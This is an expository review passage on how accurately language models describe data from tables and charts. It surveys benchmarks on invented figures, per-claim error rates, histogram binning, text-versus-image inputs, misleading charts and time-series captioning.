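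Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, found that a model's sentences can become more similar to reference descriptions while becoming less faithful to the table. They gave small models highlighted cells from Wikipedia tables and scored each sentence with BLEU, which measures similarity to the reference, and with a separate model that estimated the probability that the cells implied the sentence. The main model was LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When the prompt included five examples of tables with their descriptions, LLaDA's BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but the average probability that the table supported its sentences fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

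A version of LLaDA trained further on such pairs had the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2. But in a hand check of 30 outputs per model, only 27% of its sentences were faithful, compared with 47% for the original.

A likely explanation is that some reference texts, like the restaurant descriptions that mention unlisted prices, contain details missing from their input. One input gave only a year, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, but the reference also named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams had played the part, and the trained version named Colin Hanks. Words that match the reference raise the BLEU score even when the name is wrong.

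The models in this study are far from the current frontier, so its error rates are weak evidence about present reports, but the problem with BLEU doesn't depend on the model. The automatic measure of support is also unreliable for separating contradicted claims from unsupported ones, since it rated other invented actors as almost certain contradictions when the tables named no actor.

### Results for full reports

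Zhang and colleagues collected 457 real tables and 910 questions, such as how performance compares across car models. They gave 25 language models the tables as text in the prompt and asked for a report of several hundred words on each question. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest overall score among the models, 62.71%, while human experts who wrote reports for 50 of the questions scored 89.32%.

The overall score averages three quite different measures. DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.5% on numerical accuracy, 45.1% on coverage of the main findings, and 89.5% on general quality, which a model judged by criteria such as depth, style and coherence. So a report could read well even though about half of its tested numbers failed.

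| Tables | Numerical accuracy | General quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| Multiple | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Complex structure | 53.4% | 89.1% |
| Extremely large | 28.4% | 89.6% |

These are DeepSeek-R1's results by type of table, and the quality scores hardly change even as accuracy falls sharply. The 53.5% is the unweighted average of the four accuracy figures, so extremely large tables account for a quarter of it, although they make up only 8.3% of the collection. These tables have more than 700,000 rows on average, and the researchers cut off any table that was too long for the prompt, so most of the data never reached the model. For a report on one table of moderate size, 74.6% is the more relevant figure. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones would probably do better.

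Lin and Tang's MM-ReportBench (November 2026) has 386 tasks based on 185 tables, and a full answer includes both text and charts. The best of the 20 systems, DeepSeek-R1 with a tool for running code, scored 68.9 overall, compared with 92.3 for reports written by people. The score is not a measure of accuracy because it also covers things like how the charts look.

In a more direct test, the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen reports by hand and found invented or wrong numbers in 77 of them (38.5%). The numbers often looked plausible but were ten times too large or too small, or came from another column. In 22% of the reports, a chart did not match the data. The paper does not give the number of claims per report, so the 38.5% can't be converted into an error rate per claim.

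### What happened when a model also made charts

Lin and Tang also tested what charts contribute by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write the reports once with charts and once without. Without charts, its score for "grounded insights" fell from 57.3 to 49.1 and its score for novel insights from 35.5 to 29.3. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-4o similarly scored 55.8 on grounded insights with charts and 48.5 as a text-only system. Lin and Tang suggest that making charts may force a model to verify its data.

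This is one of the few results that connect charts with the accuracy of a written report, but Gemini drew the charts itself. To draw a bar chart of average waits, a model has to choose the columns and calculate the averages, often by running code. Any improvement could come from that work, which a model given only the finished image would not have done.

"Grounded insights" is also an average of numerical accuracy and coverage of the main findings in a reference report, and the paper doesn't report the two separately for this experiment. Either one could have fallen by 16.4 points while the other stayed the same, and if only coverage fell, charts made no difference to false figures.

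Coverage is hard to interpret. The formula divides the similarity between each sentence and each main finding by the total of all the similarities, so the score would not change if every sentence matched every finding half as closely. In the paper's example, two findings each have a closely matching sentence (similarities of 0.85 and 0.90 out of 1), yet completing the calculation gives a coverage of only 0.19 out of 1.

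Inconsistencies in the paper further reduce confidence in the result. The paper reports an overall score of 38.2 for Gemini without charts. Its formula weights text at 60% and charts at 40%, and a report without charts gets zero for the chart portion. Gemini's text score without charts would therefore have to be 63.7, which is higher than the 59.0 it achieved with charts. The paper also states that all testing took place between November 2025 and January 2026, before the release of some of the models it lists, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the testing dates, the model list or both must be wrong. The ablation is a reason to run a better experiment, but it is weak evidence that charts reduce invented figures.

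### From false claims to flawed reports

The 38.5% in MM-ReportBench is a share of reports, not of claims. If each of n claims in a report has an independent probability p of being false, the chance that the report contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% and 25 claims, this is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The expected number of false claims is n × p, which is 0.5 in this example.

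| Claims | Error rate | Expected false claims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 50 | 1% | 0.5 | 39% |

A remedy can therefore reduce false claims by making each claim more reliable or by making the report shorter or vaguer. It can also fail if it makes each claim more reliable but adds more claims, as in the last row. Systems that block unverified claims may lower both the error rate and the number of claims. A report with 25 independent claims has less than a 5% chance of containing a false one only if the error rate is about 1 in 500 or lower.

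Error rates per claim vary widely. *DataSTORM* (2026) describes a system that researches large databases and cites an SQL query for its figures. One of its developers checked 50 numerical claims from 18 reports and found that 10% misstated the result of the cited query and another 4% were uncertain. None of the queries was clearly wrong, so the model introduced the false figures when it put correct results into words. With only 50 claims checked, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 22%.

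*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count. Four systems wrote 1,440 memos about 30 companies from their official filings, which contain text as well as tables. An automatic checker extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and compared them with the filings. In the table below, the column for independent errors shows the result of applying the formula to each system's averages.

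| System | Claims per memo | Contradicted claims | Contradicted per memo | Memos affected if errors were independent | Memos affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 1.12 | 68% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 0.64 | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 0.57 | 43% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 0.63 | 47% | 41.1% |

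Fewer than 2% of the claims contradicted the filings, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such claim. People reviewed 200 of the claims that the checker had marked as contradicted and agreed with it on 94%. The number of contradictions it missed is unknown, because the paper still has blank placeholders where the results of that audit should be. The checker could not resolve another 5% to 11% of the claims. Some of those were probably unsupported, which would make the error rate higher than the share of contradicted claims.

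The formula overestimates the share of affected memos for every system because errors tend to occur together in the same memos. This is clearest for Codex. In about a third of its contradicted claims, Codex said that the company had not disclosed a figure when it had. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, one failure to find the sales growth figure led Codex to make this mistake in three sections, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%.

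If a report makes n claims and each has probability p of being false, the expected number of false claims is n × p, whether or not the errors cluster. But clustering does affect how many readers encounter a false claim. Codex, for example, had the most contradicted claims per memo but the smallest share of memos containing any.

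## What a chart passes on and what it leaves out

A chart could lower these error rates because the plotting software does calculations that the model would otherwise have to do. If the model is given a histogram of the clinics' waits instead of the twelve rows, the software has already sorted the waits into bins, such as 10 to 20 minutes, and counted the patients in each. It has also turned the counts into bar heights, chosen the range of each axis, added labels and saved the result as a grid of coloured pixels.

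The vision-language model receives only the chart's pixels. An image encoder typically cuts the picture into small square patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which the language model processes together with the words of the prompt. To state that five patients at A waited between 10 and 20 minutes, the model must match the top of a bar with a number on the vertical axis and the foot of the bar with two numbers on the horizontal axis, all in different patches.

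*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) traced how two models arrive at the value of a bar. It used synthetic vertical bar charts with whole-number values and included only cases that both models answered correctly, so it does not explain why models misread charts.

### Which calculations move to the software

Charts differ in how much they calculate. For the average wait at clinic A, the division of labour looks like this:

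| Input | What the software works out | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rows | Nothing | Add six numbers and divide by six |
| Dot plot | A position for each wait | Read six positions, then add and divide |
| Histogram | The number of waits in each bin | Estimate, because the separate waits are gone |
| Box plot | The median, the quartiles and any outliers | Guess, because even the number of patients is missing |
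| Any chart with the mean printed on it | The mean | Copy the number |

Of these charts, the box plot is the worst for estimating the mean, but it marks the median with a line at 15 minutes. A model can describe the typical patient at A just by reading that line.

A chart spares the model more work as the dataset grows. A histogram of 5,000 waiting times needs no more bars than a histogram of 12, so the model avoids the difficulties of carrying digits and reading long columns. Instead, it has to estimate heights and positions and identify which quantities cannot be read from the chart.

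### The clinics in ten-minute bins

With bins of ten minutes, the histogram contains these counts:

| Wait in minutes | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to under 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 to under 30 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 to under 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to under 50 | 1 | 0 |

The chart clearly shows the gap at A, but not the exact mean. If every wait at A were as short as its bin allows, the mean would be (5 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 15 minutes. If every wait were as long as possible, it would be just under (5 × 20 + 50) ÷ 6, or 25 minutes. Any exact mean that a model writes from this image is therefore an estimate or an invention.

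A common way to estimate the mean is to put every value at the middle of its bin. For A this gives (5 × 15 + 45) ÷ 6, or 20 minutes, which happens to match the true mean. For B it gives (15 + 5 × 25) ÷ 6, or 23.3 minutes, but the true mean is 21. A report based on these estimates would put the average wait at B 3.3 minutes above A's, when the real difference is one minute.

More patients would not narrow the limits. With bins of width w, each of n values can lie anywhere within its bin, so the total is uncertain by n × w and the mean by w. With 5,000 patients the limits are still ten minutes apart, although the midpoint estimate will usually be closer to the true mean than the width of the limits implies.

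The histogram also limits which errors a checker can identify. The sentence "A averaged 17 minutes" contradicts the rows but is compatible with the bars, so someone who has only the image can tell that it is unsupported but not that it is false. The checker therefore needs the original data, even if the writer never saw them.

Other claims can still be supported after binning. The third and fourth shortest waits are both between 10 and 20 minutes at A and between 20 and 30 at B, so the median must be higher at B. A model can establish this without adding anything up. It cannot establish which mean is higher, because B's mean could be anywhere from 18.3 to just under 28.3 minutes, and that range overlaps with A's.

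Even the comparison of medians depends on where the bins begin. If they start at 5 minutes, A has two waits between 5 and 15, three between 15 and 25, and one between 45 and 55. All six of B's waits fall between 15 and 25. Both medians are now in the same bin, so a reader can no longer tell from the chart which is higher. Plotting programs choose bin edges by a general rule that doesn't consider the question a report has to answer.

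Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, asked models for this kind of estimate. They generated 200 scientific figures and tested cheap and mid-priced versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5. They measured error as the difference between the estimate and the true mean, divided by the average of their absolute values. An estimate of 17 for clinic A would have an error of −0.16. Estimates were close to the true mean less often for histograms than for scatter or contour plots, where the models had to estimate the mean position on the vertical axis. Models generally did better at settings with more reasoning. They tended to undercount the histogram bars when there were more of them.

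Even a model that read the histograms perfectly would make some error, because Evans and colleagues scored answers against the mean of the original values, which can't be determined exactly from the bars. They also discarded answers that didn't give a number where they expected one, so a model that declined to state an exact mean would have received no credit for declining.

### Is it the picture or the summary?

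A histogram differs from raw rows in two respects, because it is an image and it also summarises. To find out which of these helps, an experiment would need all four combinations:

| | As text | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| Separate waits | Twelve rows | A picture of the twelve rows |
| Counts per bin | "A: 10–20, 5 patients; 40–50, 1 patient" | The histogram |

A histogram is an image and also summarizes the data, so comparing it with the raw rows can't show which of these differences matters. Several studies have tested the image format separately by giving models the same table as text and as a picture. If the image format itself helped, models should regularly do better with the picture.

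Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, compiled 1,600 questions. A model could answer half of them by looking up a cell, and the rest required reasoning. They also separated small tables from large ones, though a table counted as large from only 288 tokens, perhaps 70 rows as short as the clinic's. The largest models they tested were Qwen2-72B, which reads only text, and its vision-language version. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

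| Model and input | Large table, reasoning | Large table, lookup | Small table, reasoning | Small table, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, text | 29.2 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 81.3 |
| Vision-language model, image | 46.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 | 87.7 |
| Vision-language model, text | 46.8 | 78.9 | 60.7 | 88.1 |
| Vision-language model, both | 51.5 | 78.2 | 70.0 | 89.4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the image is more effective for a model of this size. But they base this on comparing the second row with the first, and the two rows are for different models. With the vision-language model, the image scored 6.4 points higher than text on reasoning about small tables, 3.5 points lower on lookups in large ones, and about the same in the other two cases. Among the six smaller vision-language models, text did better on large tables. For reasoning about small tables, supplying both forms worked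 best.

The results in TABVERSE are just as mixed. Besides the Gemma, InternVL and Gemini scores given earlier, Ahsan and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 answered 57.4% of the questions correctly from HTML text and 54.6% from the corresponding images. A gap this small is hard to interpret because they sorted the questions into easy and hard by how well GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered them from images, then drew equal numbers of each.

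*Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (Borisova, Barth and colleagues, 2025) includes tasks in which the model writes about a table, which is closer to reporting. Its 3,017 tables come from scientific papers, Wikipedia and financial reports. On average, images scored about 1% to 13% higher than text, depending on the measure. The advantage came from three of the six datasets. On the others, images and text were level or text was ahead by up to 10%. The scores measure similarity to a reference text, so, like BLEU, they may barely change when a figure is wrong. Most of the models given text were also different from those given images.

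A picture can preserve information that a text export loses. *RealHiTBench* collects 708 tables with features such as nested headers and indented row labels, and some of them use cell background colour to convey meaning, which a CSV file drops. Such tables are hard in any form, and the 25 models tested had average scores from 7 to 57 out of 100. For the largest tables, the cropping and blurring described earlier cancel any advantage of the image.

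Turning a table into a picture therefore does not reliably help. Given a picture of the twelve rows, the model still has to do the same sum, and it may also misread a digit. If charts help, it is probably because the software has summarised the data or placed them to scale. The studies of table images cannot separate these two explanations. Adding a dot plot as a condition would help to separate them, because it places every wait to scale without summarising.

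### Reading values back from a chart

An unlabelled chart has limited precision. If a vertical axis runs from 0 to 50 million over 500 pixels, each pixel stands for 100,000, so a careful reader might put a bar at 12.3 million. A model that writes 12,345,678 has invented the last five digits, even if the true value is very close to that.

Language models have quickly become better at reading charts. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) reused 107 questions that GPT-4V had answered wrongly and that several other models had also done poorly on. GPT-5 got more than 80% right on one simple set and nearly 80% on another, though each contained only 11 questions. It did poorly on harder sets, which included misleading charts and averages over several values, but still beat GPT-4o. Changing the prompt made little difference.

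One GPT-5 answer counted as an error may have been correct. The question asked approximately what percentage of cancer deaths three cancers caused together. The answer key gave 25, and GPT-5 consistently answered 24. The researchers drew a line from the top of the bar to the axis and found that 24 was closer. A checker needs a tolerance that suits the chart, just as it needs one for rounding in text.

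*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a modified version of a 53-question test designed for people. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. Claude's score is too low because it often discussed every option, which led the scoring script to mark correct answers wrong. On the three questions about a histogram, every model scored at least 98%, compared with 84% to 94% for the general public on the original test.

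The models did much worse at reading a single point on a scatterplot. GPT-5.2 Pro was right 33% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 7% and Claude 0%, compared with 85% for people. These percentages come from one question that the researchers asked 120 times with the options in varying order. Guessing would have scored 25%, so Gemini must have repeatedly preferred a wrong option, and the result may reflect something peculiar about that question. The test was also multiple choice, so a model could pick the right option from a rough reading, whereas in a report it has to supply the number itself.

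*ChartLens* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that won a competition in which models received 3,807 chart images, about half of them from real documents, and had to produce both the underlying table and a written summary. The scores for numbers are F1 out of 100, which combines the share of stated numbers that are right with the share of expected numbers that appear.

| System | Numbers in the table | Structure of the table | Numbers in the summary |
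|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 79.5 | 74.1 | 71.2 |
| Granite Vision 4.1 4B alone | 75.7 | 74.7 | 73.2 |
| ChartLens | 80.6 | 75.7 | 74.6 |

The last column is one of the few measurements of how well models report numbers when they write prose from chart images. Leaving out an expected number also lowers the score, so Gemini's result does not mean that 29% of the numbers in its summaries were false. The scores show that a model with 4 billion parameters can match a much larger one at this task. Part of ChartLens's gain came from a separate program that read the printed text in the image. Using this text to revise the summaries raised their score for numbers from 72.2 to 74.6.

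Liu and colleagues also describe a chart of bank shares that ended in February 2019. The first table extracted from it continued to December, probably because monthly series often cover whole years. Models can thus report a typical pattern instead of the one on the chart. In another case, the system read a 6 correctly but put it under "Increased a little" instead of "Increased a lot", and the summary repeated part of this error.

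### Charts that mislead

A chart can also exaggerate a difference in its data. Suppose someone draws the clinics' mean waits, 20 minutes at A and 21 at B, as bars on an axis that starts at 19. B's bar is then twice as tall as A's. A model can still recover both means by reading the axis, but if it compares only the bars' heights, it may write that patients at B waited far longer.

Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on misleading charts. On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, hardly better than the 25.6% expected from guessing. GPT-5 later scored higher on both misleading charts and charts without design flaws, but a gap remained between its scores of 55.9% and 89.5%.

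The researchers also asked three small open-weight models to write out the tables behind 56 pairs of charts. Each pair showed the same data, once misleadingly and once plainly. For each model, the two extracted tables matched exactly in only 4 of the 56 pairs, and partially in another 13 or 14. This measures how much the design changed what the model read, so it isn't the accuracy of extraction from ordinary charts. The type of flaw mattered a great deal, as the results for InternVL2.5-8B show:

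| Design flaw | Charts | Correct tables |
|---|---|---|
| Printed values that disagree with the bars or slices | 7 | 6 |
| Axis that does not start at zero | 21 | 17 |
| Axis that runs in an unusual direction | 26 | 4 |
| 3D effects | 12 | 1 |
| Two overlaid axes with different scales | 8 | 0 |

The model did best where it could copy a printed number or line up a bar with a readable axis. But recovering the numbers doesn't guarantee an accurate description. Although InternVL2.5-8B extracted most tables correctly from charts with a shortened axis, the 19 models answered only 25.1% of the questions about such charts correctly. In a small additional test, the models rated the same difference on a scale from "a little" to "a lot", and shortening the axis changed their ratings significantly for both bar and line charts. A report could therefore state both means correctly and still misdescribe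 the size of the difference between them.

Tonglet and colleagues tried several remedies on the three small models. Warning the models about the chart's specific flaw made no significant difference. Replacing the image with a table extracted from it raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points, even though many of those tables contained mistakes. Supplying both the table and the image did not significantly help, because the models kept relying on the image. Redrawing the chart from the extracted table with a plotting library's default settings significantly helped two of the three models.

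Someone who already has the data can skip the extraction and draw a sound chart from the start. The default settings in plotting programs avoid reversed axes and uneven tick marks, but they commonly fit the axis of a line chart to the data, which makes small changes look steep.

Asking a model to inspect the chart is a poor safeguard. Seto and colleagues gave three models a list of possible design flaws and asked which ones were present in each chart. The models should have returned an empty list for the 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the flaws, but Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 flaws, GPT-5.2 Pro 418, and Gemini 3 Flash 625, which is more than two per chart. Some of the complaints may be defensible, because the most common one across the models was that the chart was too small. But Claude's most frequent complaint, that the chart showed only a convenient selection of the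 data, was unsupported because nobody can establish that from the image alone.

### Errors in summaries of time series

*ChartInsighter* has the most detailed list of the errors models make in chart summaries. It reports 199 errors in the 1,083 sentences that GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote when each summarised 20 line charts.

| Type of error | Share | What the summary does |
|---|---|---|
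| Detail omission | 22.1% | Leaves out turning points or whole lines |
| Trend direction | 22.1% | Calls a rise a fall, or a fall a rise |
| Extremum | 12.6% | Calls an ordinary peak or value the highest or lowest |
| Junk description | 12.1% | Adds vague or pointless material |
| Multidimensional trend | 10.0% | Mixes up several lines or how they relate |
| Proportion perception | 9.1% | Calls a minor change "significant" |
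| Range | 4.0% | Gives the wrong start or end of a trend |
| Cyclicality | 3.5% | Finds a repeating pattern that is not there |
| Numerical value | 3.0% | States or calculates a figure wrongly |
| Stability | 1.5% | Calls fluctuating data stable, or stable data fluctuating |

Most omissions and junk descriptions are not false claims. Excluding them leaves 131 errors, or about 12 per 100 sentences instead of 18. Wrong figures are rare, but the developers say this is because the summaries seldom included anything that required calculation. Most of the false statements concern direction, extremes and relations between lines, and many of these sentences contain no number that an automatic check could test.

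The models received the data table and a text specification of the chart's axes, marks and colours, but no image. They therefore made these errors while describing data they had read as text, and a picture might prevent some of them. People, at least, recognise a rise more easily in a line than in a column of numbers.

The ChartInsighter system addresses these errors with computed statistics. One module splits each series at its important peaks and troughs, so that each segment has a fairly consistent trend. It merges neighbouring segments that vary little and calculates statistics such as the maximum, minimum and volatility of each. GPT-4 then describes the segments from these results, so it no longer has to infer the direction of a trend from hundreds of values.

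For charts with several lines, the model compares them three times and keeps the most consistent answer. Another module calculates whether the lines cross and which is higher in each period, and matches loose phrases such as "early 2008" to dates in the data. In the developers' example, it found that Google's share price stayed above Apple's throughout the period. The model drafts and extends the summary, usually over two or three rounds.

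Splitting the series introduces a new risk: the model can report the highest point of one segment as the highest overall. One draft gave Apple's maximum as 1.48, when the maximum of the whole series was 3.38. The model therefore rechecks claims about extremes and the size of changes in a last step.

Six people marked errors sentence by sentence in summaries of 75 charts. ChartInsighter made 0.14 errors per sentence, about 70% fewer than the 0.48 GPT-4 made on its own. These rates count omissions as errors, so longer and more specific summaries would have lowered them even if the number of false statements had stayed the same. The two systems also differed in several ways at once, so some of the improvement that seems to come from ChartInsighter's modules may come from its repeated drafting and voting.

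VL2NL, an older system in the same test, also used external tools for data analysis but made 1.63 errors per sentence. Many were omissions, because it was not designed to describe trends. It also frequently got maxima, minima and medians wrong, and in one example misstated Apple's average share price.

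## Experiments that compare numbers with plots as input

ChartInsighter's error counts come from models that read their data as text, so they don't show whether giving the models a line chart would have prevented the false trends. Testing this requires giving the same model the same data in both forms. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, mostly with scatterplots and time series, and their results conflict. Most of these experiments scored whether a model recognised a pattern, and only a few examined the numbers in its prose.

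### Clusters, curves and outliers

Li and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They generated 1,200 synthetic datasets for three tasks, with 100 datasets at each of four difficulty levels per task. In the cluster task, 120 points formed two to five separate groups. In the parabola task, 20 noisy points followed a curve, with three to nine of them past its turning point. In the outlier task, the points lay close to a straight line except for one that the researchers had moved.

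GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 described every dataset under five conditions, which makes 1,200 × 5 × 2 = 12,000 trials.

| Input | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| Raw rows alone | The baseline |
| Rows and a blank white image | Whether attaching any image changes the answer |
| Rows and a mismatched scatterplot | Whether a false picture misleads the model |
| Rows and the correct scatterplot | The chart as a supplement |
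| The correct scatterplot alone | The chart as a replacement |

The mismatched scatterplot showed a single cluster, a straight line, or the data as they were before the researchers moved the outlier.

The correct chart helped in all three tasks, and it generally helped most when the pattern was hard to find. With four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to give the right number when it had the chart, and Claude at least 1.7 times. The chart also made mistakes smaller. On datasets with five clusters, Claude's count was off by more than one in 51% of its responses from rows alone and in 8% with the correct chart. A wrong cluster count is a contradicted claim, so this task provides some evidence about false statements, though it covers only one statement per response. The blank image did not produce the same improvement, so the gain must have come from the chart's content.

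Whether it helped to keep the rows in the prompt with the chart depended on the task. It made little difference for clusters. For outliers, both models did as well or better with rows and chart together than with the chart alone, probably because they had to identify one particular point. For parabolas, the rows could lower performance. On curves with five points past the turning point, Claude succeeded 3.7 times as often with the chart alone as with both. GPT-4.1 showed a small effect in the same direction on the hardest curves.

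On those hardest curves, with three points past the turning point, Claude almost never recognised a parabola in any condition. It used the words "logarithmic", "logistic" or "sigmoid" in 25% of its responses from rows alone and in 91% when it had the correct chart. Such curves level off without turning back, which conflicts with the last three points.

Mismatched charts hurt performance the most. In the parabola task, the model had fewer than half as many successes with a chart of a straight line as in any other condition, although the prompt also contained the correct rows. In the cluster task, both models tended to answer "two", whatever the true number. Their responses mentioned the disagreement between the chart and the rows in only 7 of the 800 cluster trials with a mismatched chart. Supplying both rows and a chart is therefore not a reliable way to get a model to check one against the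 other.

The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of charts, because Li and colleagues shuffled the points before pasting them into the prompt. To notice a curve, a model given only the rows had to sort 20 pairs of numbers by horizontal position, which plotting software does automatically. Monthly waiting times in a real file are usually already in order.

### Shorter answers with fewer statistics

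As the first section described, both models wrote less and used fewer terms for summary statistics when they were given only the chart. GPT-4.1's responses averaged 884 tokens across all conditions and Claude's averaged 288, partly because GPT-4.1 often copied out the entire dataset before analysing it when it had no accurate chart. *KairosVL* (2026), which describes a model for reasoning about time series, reports that commercial models also copied large amounts of a series into their reasoning when they received it as text. They sometimes ran past the limit on response length, and they answered less accurately than they did from an image.

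Charts may reduce invented numbers because models state fewer statistics when describing them. A model shown a dot plot of the clinics' waiting times might write only that one patient at A waited much longer than the others. If it were given the rows instead, it might also state the mean, range and variance, and could get each one wrong.

A calculation with hypothetical error rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose a draft written from rows contains six statements about patterns, of which 5% are false on average, and four statistics, of which 30% are false. The expected number of false claims is 6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.30 = 1.5 out of ten, a claim error rate of 15%. If the draft written from a chart keeps the six patterns but has only one statistic, the expected number is 0.6 out of seven, or about 9%. The claim error rate falls by more than a third even though the error rate for each kind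 of statement is unchanged.

The rate of false claims could also rise. A model that states an exact mean from an unlabelled plot has to estimate it from the positions of the dots. If these estimates were wrong 90% of the time, the chart-based draft would have 1.2 false claims out of seven, or 17%.

Li and colleagues' results can't settle which of these cases is closer to the truth, because the researchers counted terms such as those for the mean and the variance, not invented numbers. They included a term whether or not a figure followed it and whether or not that figure was correct, so the number of false figures may not have halved when the number of terms did.

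### Long signals and one small table

Evidence from a year earlier favoured charts more strongly. In *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models*, Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues (2024) compared text with plots on eight tasks, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each. The tasks included naming the type of a function, counting clusters, matching a curve with its rate of change, and detecting a fall from a phone's motion sensors. The models did better with plots in 38 of the 42 results.

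Those 42 results are combinations of task, model and number of worked examples, so they are not 42 independent tests. The researchers could test for statistical significance only on the 24 results from synthetic data. Models did significantly better with plots in 17 of these and with numbers in one. In that one, GPT-4o was 17 percentage points more accurate with numbers when matching a quadratic curve with the line that gives its slope. The task required working out how steep the curve was as well as which way it bent.

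Plots helped most when the text was extremely long. In the fall-detection test, each recording contained 11,520 values (15 seconds of six channels at 128 readings a second). With ten worked examples in the prompt, plots raised GPT-4o's F1 score by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had to downsample the signals to fit the text into GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens, so the text may also have contained less information. Plots also reduced the input cost of one question in the activity-recognition test with five examples, from about 32 cents to 3 cents.

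One task used a table similar to those people put into reports. The models received 30 days of figures for a person's training load and had to decide whether the past week was heavier or lighter than the month as a whole. Replacing the table with a bar chart raised the F1 score of Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.07 but lowered the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's by 0.08. Daswani and colleagues had not expected a chart to help with so few numbers.

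*A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (Liu, Liu and Prakash, 2024) reported even larger gains from VL-Time, which gives a model plots instead of numbers. On six classification tasks, including whale calls and heart rhythms, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by an average of 17% without worked examples and 140% with them. These are averages of relative changes, and one task dominates the 140%. On that task, recognising activities such as walking or sitting, accuracy rose by 433%, from 12.5% (below the 16.7% expected from guessing) to 66.7%. The median gain with examples was about 81%.

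VL-Time also added a planning step, in which the model chose the type of plot and wrote hints about what to look for. When Liu, Liu and Prakash removed this step, accuracy on whale calls fell almost to chance. The calls stand out in a plot of sound frequencies over time, and software has to calculate those frequencies before drawing the plot. Some of the apparent benefit of using a picture therefore came from this calculation. The length of the text mattered as well. A single whale recording took up to 60,000 tokens as numbers and 85 as an image, so a text prompt for a task with two classes had room for only one example.

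In both studies the models answered with labels or counts, so neither could detect false statements in prose.

### Writing captions for time series

*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing narration. In this benchmark, a model writes a paragraph of four or five sentences about a time series, such as border crossings, food supply or weekly sales at a Walmart store. There are 1,746 series, with an average of 27 values each. Each series has a reference caption that people rewrote from a model-written draft. The model receives the values, a line plot, and context such as the place and the long-run average, but not the mean, maximum or minimum of the series itself.

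Two of the scores concern numbers. The numeric fidelity score compares the numbers in the caption with those in the reference. It depends mostly on whether the caption includes the reference's numbers, so omissions lower it. The other score is closer to a claim error rate. A language model extracts any mean, maximum, minimum or standard deviation that the caption states, and a program accepts each figure within 5% of the true value. For clinic A, it would accept any mean from 19 to 21 minutes, even though 21 is the average at B. This score doesn't penalise omitted statistics, and it doesn't check explanations or the direction of trends.

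The better models rarely misreported the highest value but made more mistakes with the mean, which they had to calculate.

| Model | Stated means correct | Stated maxima correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 48.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o | 92.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | 99.5% |

All of these models were given the plot. The benchmark's scores for standard deviation are best set aside. In three subject areas, every model for which the paper gives a breakdown scored zero, including one that wrote a program to calculate its statistics, which suggests that the scoring failed.

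Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues measured the plot's contribution by removing it and keeping the numbers and context. They conclude that the plot adds little to most models' captions. For Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen-VL, removing it hardly changed the similarity between the captions and the references. However, the accuracy of the stated statistics changed more than that conclusion suggests. The table below gives the percentage correct without a plot and, in brackets, the change in percentage points when the model also had a line plot.

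| Model | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 8B | 42.0 (+12.9) | 80.8 (+7.3) | 75.9 (−8.5) |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 54.0 (+6.9) | 86.1 (+5.8) | 66.7 (+8.2) |
| Qwen-VL | 45.1 (−1.1) | 66.1 (+11.4) | 53.5 (−0.6) |

All three models reported the maximum more accurately with the plot, which makes sense because a peak is easy to see on a line. The results for means and minima were mixed. With Idefics2, the plot made the captions much less similar to the references and lowered the numeric fidelity score by 17 points. These are small, old models, and the comparison covers only part of the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether plots help in general.

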